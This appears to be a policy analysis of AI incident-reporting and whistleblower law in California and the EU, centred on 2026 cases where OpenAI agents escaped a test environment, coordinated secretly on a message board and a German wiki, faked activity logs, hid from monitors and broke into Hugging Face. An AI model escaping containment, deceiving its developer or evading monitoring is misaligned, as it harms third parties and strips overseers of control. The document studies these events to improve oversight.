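The main argument for narrow triggers is that officials have limited time. Cal OES has to review every incident report developers submit, and AI models misbehave often. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If companies had to report each attempt, or did so to be safe, officials could easily overlook a serious one.

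This argument is weaker than it looks, because there are few frontier developers and a four-item report takes little time to read. Companies could also report serious events at once and send reports of routine ones together every few months, as they already do with summaries of internal risks. Arnold and Llerena recommend a brief report for a wide range of events and a detailed one for the worst.

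A better argument is that a duty to report every failure a company detects could give it a reason to monitor its models less closely. A supervisor could then receive more reports but know less about what was going wrong. Arnold and Llerena similarly warn that a company that must disclose its risk assessments may do fewer or weaker ones unless the law sets minimum standards.

But narrow triggers do not remove the incentive to monitor less. SB 53's reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, and a company that barely monitors its agents will rarely discover that one has deceived it. Minimum monitoring standards would address the problem more directly and make a wider trigger safer to adopt. The Code's expectation that companies search for incidents is a modest step toward such standards.

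A detailed report of how an agent escaped might help an attacker. That risk justifies strict confidentiality and perhaps a short first notice while engineers fix the flaw, but it is a poor reason to keep the incident from the supervisor altogether.

New York may be the first to change what companies must report. DWT notes that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad authority to make rules, which California's law did not give to Cal OES. A rule probably could not add near misses to the legislature's definition, but it might clarify what evidence shows "materially increased" catastrophic risk. Companies would then have less room to decide that a warning sign did not have to be reported.

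## Whether the 2026 AI agent incidents reached regulators in time

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so it fell outside three of the four categories of incident that developers must report in California. By mid-September the public had learned of other cases in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reached outside systems. There is no sign that any regulator heard of a problem before the agents had reached those systems.

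### Six weeks of signals before the breach

Most of the known dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which the company published with a technical report on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes a June alert disclosed in the technical report. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* covers Hugging Face's own announcement.

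| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the start of the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a first message for other agents on an internal OpenAI service | 60 before |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission | 46 before |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and the internet access | About 6 weeks before |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue | 14 before |
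| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage; it later resumes the evaluations | 6 before |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and widen their access over the following days | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | 5 after |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring flags unusual activity | 8 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face | 9 after |
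| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | 10 after |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | 46 after |

Some of OpenAI's staff therefore knew about six weeks before the breach that agents were getting online when they should not have been able to. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that agents had built themselves a message board, although another team had seen it in May. The on-call staff who looked into the June alert traced it to the same message board but decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. The technical report says that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

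Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, contained it and told law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible, at least three days before OpenAI's monitoring issued an alert. By then about 700 agents had joined the attack. They had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI's records contained plenty of evidence. Its models write out their reasoning as they work, and one agent had written that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". But Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the Centre for European Policy, that such a line is much easier to find afterwards than among millions of runs in progress.

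The date of the earliest known warning sign also became earlier as OpenAI released more information. According to Küsters, OpenAI staff said at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August that an outage had led them to discover the message board roughly two months after agents started using it. Three weeks later, the technical report added the sightings in May and June. Until late August, an official trying to work out when OpenAI had discovered the problem, and so when a reporting period should have started, would probably have used the wrong date.

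Outside investigators could not fully establish what OpenAI knew and when, so the public depends largely on the company's own account. OpenAI let researchers from the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examine the incident, but their investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The investigation left out the sightings in May and OpenAI's detection of the breach on 19 July. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the incident.

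### What an earlier report could have changed

If the law had required OpenAI to report the agents' behaviour even if it had caused no harm, the warning time would have depended on which sign of that behaviour started the reporting period and how long the period was. The figures below are calculated as if the harm began when the intrusion did and OpenAI reported on the last permitted day.

| Sign that starts the deadline | Warning time with 72 hours to report | Warning time with 15 days to report |
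|---|---|---|
| Agents' internet access, 26 May | 43 days | 31 days |
| Monitoring alert, 27 June | 11 days | −1 day |
| Security incident, 5 July | 3 days | −9 days |
| Detection of the breach, 19 July | −11 days | −23 days |

Current American law comes closest to the last row. If OpenAI had been required to report the breach, New York's 72-hour deadline would have brought the report forward by 12 days compared with California's 15-day deadline, but the report would still have arrived 11 days late. A wider reporting trigger would have helped more than a shorter deadline. By late June, a supervisor would have needed both, because a report on the 27 June alert could have arrived as late as 12 July under a 15-day rule.

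Telling regulators in time would not have guaranteed that they acted in time. OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June even though they could examine the agents' activity directly, and an official reading a short form would have known much less. But a capable supervisor could have asked why agents kept reaching the internet from places where OpenAI had not allowed it, and whether senior managers knew.

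A regulator might also have found the weakness without any report. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that many security experts think basic security controls could have prevented many of these incidents. OpenAI itself blames them partly on insufficient controls and on models that improved faster than it had expected. An inspector could have looked for missing controls in the spring, much as the FSA could have compared Northern Rock's funding with other banks' before lenders withdrew.

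### Whether the breach met California's definition

Only SB 53's fourth category, in which a model deceives its developer, could plausibly have covered the breach. Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) reviewed its conditions in July and found room for doubt about each.

The agents tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers after getting around its restrictions, which may count as using deceptive techniques against OpenAI. In July it was unclear whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. Later evidence made the deception condition easier to meet. According to Mission Local, METR's report described agents that left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs.

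The Act's exemption for evaluations probably did not apply, because it covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a controlled setting and, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, had not designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstated the exemption when it reported that the Act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

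The remaining condition concerns "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider the breach far from a disaster that injures dozens of people or destroys $1 billion of property. They accept that agents able to hack on their own could do more damage, but say that most improvements in AI capabilities could too.

There is also a reasonable case that the breach revealed a material increase in catastrophic risk. SB 53's definition of such risk mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the breach involved both on a small scale. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" for the world because it showed that capable agents could get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human had directed. That description is hard to reconcile with the view that the breach revealed no material increase in risk,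 though a lawyer could still argue that the risk was not catastrophic.

California officials took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The office later told the news site that lawmakers had not meant the Act to cover every cybersecurity incident at AI companies.

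Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their fuller accounts, so the evidence about faked logs was not yet public. Even so, a developer whose agents break into another business can now cite Snow's answer on the Hugging Face case as a reason not to file a report.

A compulsory report might have told California little in this case. If OpenAI had counted 15 days from 19 July, it could have sent Cal OES four short items on 3 August, 13 days after announcing its role. KQED reported that a spokesperson had told Bloomberg the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities. A duty to report matters more when a company would otherwise stay silent, and OpenAI had not yet told the public about two other cases from the spring.

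### Europe's exemption for models still in testing

Senior officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the European Commission privately before their incidents became public, Foo reported for Reuters. OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day, so the Commission probably heard about a day before the public at most, and at least nine days after the intrusion began. OpenAI also reported the breach to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

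It is less clear that OpenAI had to report the breach. Küsters argues that the breach probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and Küsters reads Article 55's duty to report serious incidents as applying only to models already on the market. The model that drove the attack was an unreleased internal research model, and OpenAI was running an internal evaluation.

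But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Lawmakers and legal experts disagree about how this limit applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems, according to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service. OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, although OpenAI did not mean to run a real-world test.

A released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved. DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, points out that Sol was already available in Europe, so OpenAI had a duty to secure it and report serious incidents involving it. OpenAI says Sol played a smaller role. Sol agents reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. That may have been enough to bring the breach within the Act, but the same argument would not cover an incident involving only unreleased models.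 *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) likewise concludes that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

The Commission has acted as though the Act applies. In July its officials said they would see whether they needed to follow up more formally. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, announced that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules" and had sent both companies requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported this. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, and legal experts still disputed whether the Act applied.

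The Commission's reading fits the Act's purpose better. Companies run their most demanding tests before releasing a model, often with some safeguards switched off. An exemption that covered escapes would therefore leave the AI Office uninformed when the danger may be greatest. But companies have a serious argument against reporting, based on the Act's text, and a company that had not already announced its incident would have more reason to use that argument.

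### The German wiki

For about two months in the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German-language programming site, to exchange tips on cheating in tests, hacking and hiding from human monitors. Researchers found about 17,000 posts on the wiki, which had received around 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

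The wiki's moderators seem to have noticed first. Nolan (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that they began deleting the pages in June, and that one agent responded by posting directions to a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site. The Nightingale Collective, independent researchers who pieced together the deleted pages, inferred that OpenAI's staff had found out and shut the agents down.

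Nightingale published its findings on 4 September, at least 66 days after the moderators began deleting pages. OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day but did not say when it had learned of it. Reuters reported that the company's leadership had known for weeks. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach whether it knew of any similar cases, and Ryan says it refused to answer.

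On 7 September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, would not say when it arrived. A report in June would have given the AI Office a reason to ask about OpenAI's agents before they attacked Hugging Face, but one in September would have added little to what was already in the news. Regnier's confirmation is better evidence than Euractiv's claim on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident at all.

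The Code of Practice gives OpenAI a plausible excuse for a late report. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that the case does not clearly fit the Code's deadlines for cybersecurity breaches or serious harm, because the agents stole nothing from the wiki and nobody has shown that they did measurable harm. The incident was probably still a valuable warning for a supervisor. It showed agents secretly coordinating on an outside website, and they later did something similar before the Hugging Face attack.

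Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that American transparency laws would not have covered these events either. Cal OES, California's emergency agency, accepts reports from the public, but the volunteers who run an old German wiki would have had little reason to know that.

### RubyGems and Anthropic's tests

Independent security researchers also exposed the RubyGems incident. On 11 September they reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May. They said the agents had, among other things, tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI responded that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about security flaws.

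A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. At least 103 days passed between the agents' activity and the researchers' publication. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report "serious incidents" fairly narrowly, since the company reported the much more serious attack on Hugging Face.

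There was probably no serious incident to report if OpenAI's account of RubyGems is right, but if the researchers are right, there may have been an attempted attack on a registry that many programmers rely on. To decide between the two accounts, the AI Office would need to see the agents' logs, which OpenAI holds. A reporting duty is weak in a case like this because the supervisor receives information to check only if the company's own view of what happened requires a report.

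Anthropic disclosed its cases without outside researchers forcing it to. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, it said that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. It had already told the Commission privately, but only after the intrusions had happened.

Judging by the timing, OpenAI's announcement may have prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases, or at least to publish them. In the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing. If one company's disclosure leads others to search their own records, an early alert from a supervisor could do the same, as NASA's alerts do for airlines. California's annual summary would come too late for that.

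In July, KQED noted that Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers had not revealed any comparable events, but that such events might still have occurred. Meta's later disclosure supports this point.

### Proposals to widen the trigger

Arnold and Llerena propose a wider trigger, under which loss of control or deception would be sufficient but not necessary to require a report. This would avoid much of the argument over whether the Hugging Face agents had deceived OpenAI. It would probably also cover the agents' internet access in May and their use of the German wiki.

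They also want the law to focus less on model releases and more on what companies do with unreleased models. For example, the model behind the Hugging Face attack was a highly capable internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so SB 53 would not have required a transparency report for it. Companies are also likely to be the first and heaviest users of their own best models, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their customers get.

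The proposal is weaker on speed. Arnold and Llerena would require a rapid response to a small number of severe incidents but think that many others, "including those like the Hugging Face breach", could allow more relaxed deadlines. Longer deadlines would let engineers concentrate on fixing the problem, and they make sense if reports are meant to help lawmakers learn. They work less well for prevention, since a report on the 27 June alert would have had to arrive within two weeks to help. Arnold and Llerena also suggest a simple notice first and details later, which is a good compromise as long as the notice is due within a few days and covers warning signs as well as completed attacks.

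Arnold and Llerena would also let agencies make rules and investigate. Once agencies understood a type of event well, they could use rules to narrow the trigger again and stop receiving reports about it. Investigators could get answers that companies had not volunteered. Much outside scrutiny now depends on the companies' permission. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Fortune that groups such as METR have access "entirely at OpenAI's discretion" and need to stay on good enough terms to keep it.

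Regulators could also share more of the information they receive. Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and EU countries to make confidentiality agreements with other countries, and Arnold and Llerena suggest using it to exchange information about AI security incidents. The United States could then learn from reports that companies must file in the EU but not in California.

Küsters wants the European Commission to clarify, perhaps through the Code of Practice or guidance on Article 55, how companies should report serious incidents that happen before a model reaches the market. Küsters compares this with independent accident investigation in aviation, which covers test flights as well as ordinary ones. Guidance would be quicker than amending the Act, but if a court read the exemption broadly, guidance could not override it.

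Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach. Nathan Calvin thinks it would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits and require companies to take more steps against loss of control. Wiener is defending his own bill while running for Congress, and nobody can know how companies would have applied it. Still, annual audits would have given someone outside OpenAI a reason to examine its safeguards before an incident.

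OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but since the breach they have publicly called on California to strengthen SB 53. This weakens the argument that developers could not bear wider reporting, since the company with the most embarrassing incidents to report is asking for a stronger law. Newsom's office says the Act "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the legislature would have to widen the definition of a critical safety incident, because Cal OES cannot do so by itself.

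### OpenAI's disclosure framework

When OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident on 5 September, it said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such events and promised a framework within weeks. It also said it was working with dozens of government agencies around the world on the issue, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

OpenAI published the framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, 11 days later, on 16 September. Any employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI will publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, will take longer. The company may issue an early notice while it investigates, but legal and security obligations can delay the details.

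The framework covers far more than SB 53. OpenAI says it favours disclosure even when it is unsure how much an incident matters, and it published six new cases the same day. In some of them, models had concealed mistakes, invented missing data or left instructions for hiding their cheating. OpenAI found 27 summaries in which an unreleased model described its own work and included directions to ignore its developer's messages.

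Several of these cases look like deception of the developer, and some happened during training, where the exemption for evaluations would be hard to invoke. If SB 53 did not require reports on them, the main reason was probably the separate condition about catastrophic risk. If the legislature removed that condition, officials could learn about much more deception, but they would also receive reports of many minor cases.

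Some of the new disclosures were very late. The public learned of the earliest incident, from October 2025, more than ten months after it happened. OpenAI says all six reports cover behaviour it had observed in the previous six months. If so, OpenAI took more than four months to notice the October incident, and no reporting period could have started before then.

The slower track is the framework's main weakness. The Hugging Face, German wiki and RubyGems incidents all involved third parties, so the cases where outsiders most needed a prompt warning would generally have the least predictable deadline. The framework is also voluntary, and OpenAI could change it. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the company hoped the framework would inform shared standards and regulations.

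OpenAI employees who think the company should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leadership if reviewers overrule them. An appeal might have helped in May, when one team saw the agents' messages but the leaders who later handled the outage did not know about them. It would help much less if senior leaders already knew about an incident and preferred to keep it quiet, which unnamed employees told Reuters was the case with the wiki.

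## Whom AI whistleblower laws protect and where a report goes

Employees told Reuters that OpenAI's leaders had known about the German wiki for weeks. California's whistleblower statutes do not protect that disclosure, because they cover only reports to officials and to people inside the company. If the employees had gone to the state's Attorney General instead, their protection would have depended on their jobs, what they reasonably believed and whether the company seemed to have broken a law.

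Suppose Dana works in San Francisco for a large frontier developer. The company promised in its published safety framework to test each new model's hacking skills before staff use the model extensively. Dana learns that managers skipped the tests to meet a deadline and that several departments already rely on the model. The model has not harmed anyone so far.

### Telling the Attorney General about a broken framework

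SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so the managers broke the law when they failed to follow the company's framework. This helps Dana, because whistleblower laws generally protect reports of illegal conduct better than reports of dangerous but legal conduct.

The Act's own protections apply to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". If Dana is on the team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, she almost certainly qualifies. According to the text in AGORA, she may inform the Attorney General, a federal authority, her managers, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or fix the problem.

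Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the country's. The rest of the Act makes it fairly clear that the term means California's, because it lets the Attorney General pass employees' reports on to the federal government, a provision that would make little sense for a federal official. The term "federal authority" is vaguer and may not include members of Congress.

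The company cannot use a contract or policy to stop Dana from making these disclosures. Even if she signed a confidentiality agreement when she joined, she can still tell the Attorney General about the skipped tests, though the company could probably enforce the agreement if she told a newspaper. This ban matters in practice because AI companies have used restrictive agreements before.

Dana can call the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. The Attorney General can sue the company over the breach and share Dana's report with the governor, the legislature and other agencies. California's public records law does not cover the report. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of such reports, without names.

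### What Dana has to believe

Dana needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information shows a violation, but she does not have to prove that the company broke the law. California's courts have recently read the "reasonable cause" standard generously.

In a 2025 case, an employee named Contreras complained that Green Thumb was breaking an equal-pay law, though he later admitted that the difference in pay had nothing to do with sex, race or ethnicity. A jury found for him, but the trial judge overturned the whistleblower part of the verdict. The appeal court restored it, according to Manatt's *Reasonable—But Incorrect—Belief Can Support Whistleblower Claim in California*. CDF Labor Law (2025) quotes the court as saying that an employee can be wrong about the law, the facts or both. A jury generally decides whether the mistake was reasonable. A state official had indicated that there might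 be a violation, which helped Contreras's case.

The case concerned California's general whistleblower statute, but SB 53 uses the same phrase. If Dana misreads an ambiguous sentence in the framework, she probably keeps her protection. An official statement can make a belief harder to defend. Cal OES has said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the reporting threshold, so an employee who now claims a company illegally failed to report a similar breach would have to explain why they disagreed with the agency.

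Dana's position would be much weaker if the framework said only that the company "considers" testing models before wide internal use. Skipping the tests might then break no law, and she would have to rely on the Act's other protected subject, a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk.

The danger must then meet the Act's high threshold for catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from early 2026, points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not be enough, and that a risk of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents might not be either. A cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out falls outside the definition, whatever its size, unless it fits one of the other categories. Dana may be sure that the untested model is dangerous without knowing whether the danger is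 of a kind and size that the Act covers.

So a vague framework, besides being easier to obey, leaves employees with fewer violations to report.

### The company's anonymous channel

Dana may prefer to raise the matter inside the company first. Large developers must give covered employees a reasonable way to report such concerns anonymously. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates, and share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses a particular officer or director, the company doesn't have to share it with that person.

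The quarterly briefing is probably the most useful part, because it can get a concern past the managers who caused the problem. It might have helped at OpenAI, where the leaders who handled the July outage did not hear about the agents' message board.

But an internal channel could be too slow for an urgent problem. If someone at OpenAI had used such a channel to report the agents' internet access on 26 May, the first monthly update would have been due around 25 June, 16 days before the intrusion at Hugging Face began. The directors might not have heard until late August. SB 53 does not make employees wait for an internal answer before they go to the Attorney General, and waiting would have been a mistake in a case like that one.

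The Institute for Law & AI expects companies to be able to work out who made many of the anonymous reports, especially if only a small safety team can use the channel. The Act does not explicitly forbid companies to try. It also doesn't specify who should run the channel, and some employees will hesitate to use one run by the company's lawyers.

An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who reports an honest hunch, and whose name then gets out, may therefore have no claim under the Act even though they used the channel properly.

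### If the company fires her

Suppose the company dismisses Dana a month after she calls the hotline. She can sue, and she first has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

She can also ask for a temporary order while the case continues. The judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and must consider whether refusing would deter her colleagues from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal. If she wins the case, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

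Luskin complains that SB 53 does not mention back pay, compensation or punitive damages. This matters less for Dana, because she reported a violation of the law and can also sue under the general statute. That statute makes an employer liable for damages, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), and SB 53 lets employees combine its remedies with those of other laws. The omission is a bigger problem for an employee who reported a catastrophic danger but no violation, because that employee may have to argue in court about what compensation is available. Luskin adds that the Act permits arbitration agreements, so some of these disputes could be decided in private hearings.

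Under the general statute, the official penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per employee for each violation, or 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. The $1 million penalty for violating a framework does not apply to retaliation. A company deciding whether to fire Dana would worry far more about her lawsuit and the publicity than about a $10,000 penalty.

### If Dana is outside the safety team

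Suppose instead that Dana designs the company's chatbot and hears about the skipped tests from a friend. She is probably not a covered employee, but the definition is unclear and a court may have to interpret it. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it could cover anyone who works on information security, since stolen model weights can lead to a critical safety incident, or only the few people who deal with catastrophic risk.

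Dana would still be protected if she made this report. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, reproduced in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024), protects any employee who reasonably believes they are reporting a violation of state or federal law, and SB 53 confirms that this includes violations of its own rules. Dana could therefore report the broken framework, a false public statement about risk or a missing incident report. She could report to any government agency, including Cal OES, which is not on the list SB 53 gives the safety team.

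Section 1102.5 also protects employees who refuse to take part in something that would break the law, so Dana could decline to build a product on the untested model if building it would itself breach the framework. Employers cannot punish someone because a relative blew the whistle, either. The Institute for Law & AI criticises SB 53 for leaving out family members, and notes that couples in the Bay Area often both work in AI. Section 1102.5 fills much of that gap, but only where it protects the relative's report.

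It does not protect Dana if she reports a danger that breaks no law. She might still claim wrongful dismissal under California's common law, which Luskin thinks gives AI employees significant rights, but she would be relying on judges' past decisions instead of a statute written for her situation.

A less obvious problem is that section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against someone for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets. A company could argue that its test results, or even its decision about which tests to skip, were trade secrets. SB 53's protections for covered employees contain no such exception. SB 53 also bans contracts that block disclosures, whereas section 1102.5 mentions only rules, regulations and policies. A court might well treat a standard confidentiality agreement as a policy, but under SB 53 the safety team does not have to rely on that interpretation.

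Dana may not be able to use the anonymous channel either. Companies don't have to open it to anyone except covered employees, though some may let everyone use it.

Neither statute protects independent contractors, and this is the largest gap in coverage. AI companies often hire them to attack models in search of weaknesses and to run safety evaluations, so contractors may see a problem before permanent staff do. A contractor who works full-time for one company for years could argue that they are really an employee. Section 1102.5 also counts some "client employers" as employers, which may help workers supplied by a staffing agency. Employees of an outside testing organisation would find it harder to make either argument.

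An employee of a smaller company who does not know how much computing power went into a model cannot be sure that SB 53 applies to their employer. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one.

### The argument over the September amendments

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected many more people than the final law. In July 2025, the bill covered employees and contractors of large developers who reported risks or noncompliance, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Early drafts also covered board members and corporate officers. The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit news site, traced the narrower definition to amendments made between 2 and 5 September. When its reporter asked Scott Wiener, the bill's author, why the text had changed, he could not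 recall the details.

Several early supporters were disappointed. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers, called the narrower scope "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said an employee would now need "a crystal ball" to be confident of proving how much damage a risk would cause. The Public Press compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, which protect contractors as well as employees and cover safety hazards that break no law. The vetoed SB 1047 would also have protected contractors and advisers.

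Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, defended the compromise, saying that if too many people had these protections, more of them might use them unfairly, and that the companies had a real interest in keeping trade secrets. This would be a good argument against protecting people who go to the press, but it is weaker against a law that protects only reports to officials and colleagues and keeps the officials' copies out of public records.

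The Institute for Law & AI criticises many of the same limits but is more positive about the law as a whole. In its view, SB 53's major success is that employees can now report far more safety problems to the authorities. Because SB 53 made a large developer's framework legally binding, section 1102.5 now protects every employee who reports a breach of it, and the September amendments left that protection in place.

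The critics are right that SB 53 leaves gaps for contractors and for serious dangers that fall short of the catastrophic threshold. New York will rely on its general whistleblower law for AI companies, and that law covers a danger to public health or safety without requiring 50 victims. But SB 53 does protect employees before harm occurs, contrary to the Public Press's description. Dana can report the skipped tests before the model causes any harm, whichever team she works on. An employee needs a reasonable belief about the danger, not proof, so Rosenberg's crystal ball comparison also overstates the burden.

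### The same report in Europe

If Dana worked in the company's Paris office, she would rely on Article 87 of the AI Act. This single sentence, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act.

That protection began on 2 August 2026. Before then, workers who reported a breach of the AI Act were protected only if the breach also fell under another law that the Directive covered, such as one on product safety or privacy. The EU has postponed the Act's high-risk rules, but according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), provisions that were not postponed still start on 2 August. Article 87 appears to be one of them.

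The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) protects far more people than SB 53 does. It covers employees, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, trainees, former staff, job applicants and people who work for contractors and suppliers, so Dana's job title would not matter. It also covers colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report.

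Dana would need reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and concerned a breach that the Directive covers. Ignoring a framework is not automatically a breach in Europe, because the Code of Practice is voluntary, so she would have to connect the skipped tests to the duty in Article 55 to assess and mitigate systemic risks. That should not be difficult, because the duty is so broad and the Directive also covers reasonable suspicions, attempts to hide a breach and conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. A broad principle gives employees plenty to report, while in California what they can report depends much more on what the company chose to promise.

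In her example, the company uses the untested model only internally, and the Future of Life Institute considers it unclear whether the Directive protects reports about risks that arise solely from internal use. As with the Hugging Face breach, the answer may depend on how far the AI Act applies before a company releases a model.

Dana could report inside the company or go straight to the authorities. She could also go public if they took no appropriate action within the time allowed, usually three months, or at once if she reasonably believed there was an imminent or manifest danger to the public. California's statutes have no equivalent.

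If the company then dismissed her, she would have to show only that she had made a report and had been dismissed. The law would presume retaliation, and the company would have to prove that it had good grounds for the dismissal. In California, she would first have to link the dismissal to her report. The Directive also provides for full compensation, protects disclosures of trade secrets that are necessary to reveal a breach, and prevents arbitration agreements from waiving these rights.

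A lot depends on the country, because each member state carries out the Directive through its own law. A 2024 European Commission review found that several states needed to improve the range of breaches they covered or their protection against retaliation. The Future of Life Institute warned that some might be late in adding the AI Act to their laws.

| Dana's position | What protects a report that the company broke its framework | What protects a report of a danger that breaks no law | Outside bodies she can tell with protection |
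|---|---|---|---|
| Covered employee in California | SB 53 and section 1102.5 | SB 53, if the danger is catastrophic | Attorney General or a federal authority; for a violation, any government agency |
| Other employee in California | Section 1102.5 | Neither statute | Any government agency, for a violation |
| Independent contractor in California | Neither statute | Neither statute | None |
| Employee or contractor under EU law | The Directive, if the facts suggest a breach of the AI Act | Usually nothing | National authorities and the AI Office; the public in some cases |

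### The AI Office's tool, and who can use it from abroad

In November 2025 the AI Office opened its own reporting channel for insiders. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can send reports and documents anonymously in any EU language. A secure inbox lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is. The Directive protects people who report to EU bodies on the same terms as those who report to national authorities, so Dana could write to the AI Office from Paris and have the same protection.

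According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within 14 whether it can handle the case. It reports on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. These deadlines are for replying to the whistleblower, and officials can act sooner. If they took the full three months to reply to a warning like the one OpenAI's staff had in late May, the reply would arrive after the breach.

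Dana could also use the tool from San Francisco. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), an assessment by a group that supports AI whistleblowers, lists the benefits as strong promises of confidentiality, officials who know the subject, and an authority that can act on what she tells it. Only three staff members receive the reports, and they need her consent to share anything that identifies her. AIWI advised on the tool's policies, so it isn't neutral, and it acknowledges that it cannot verify how well the protections work in practice.

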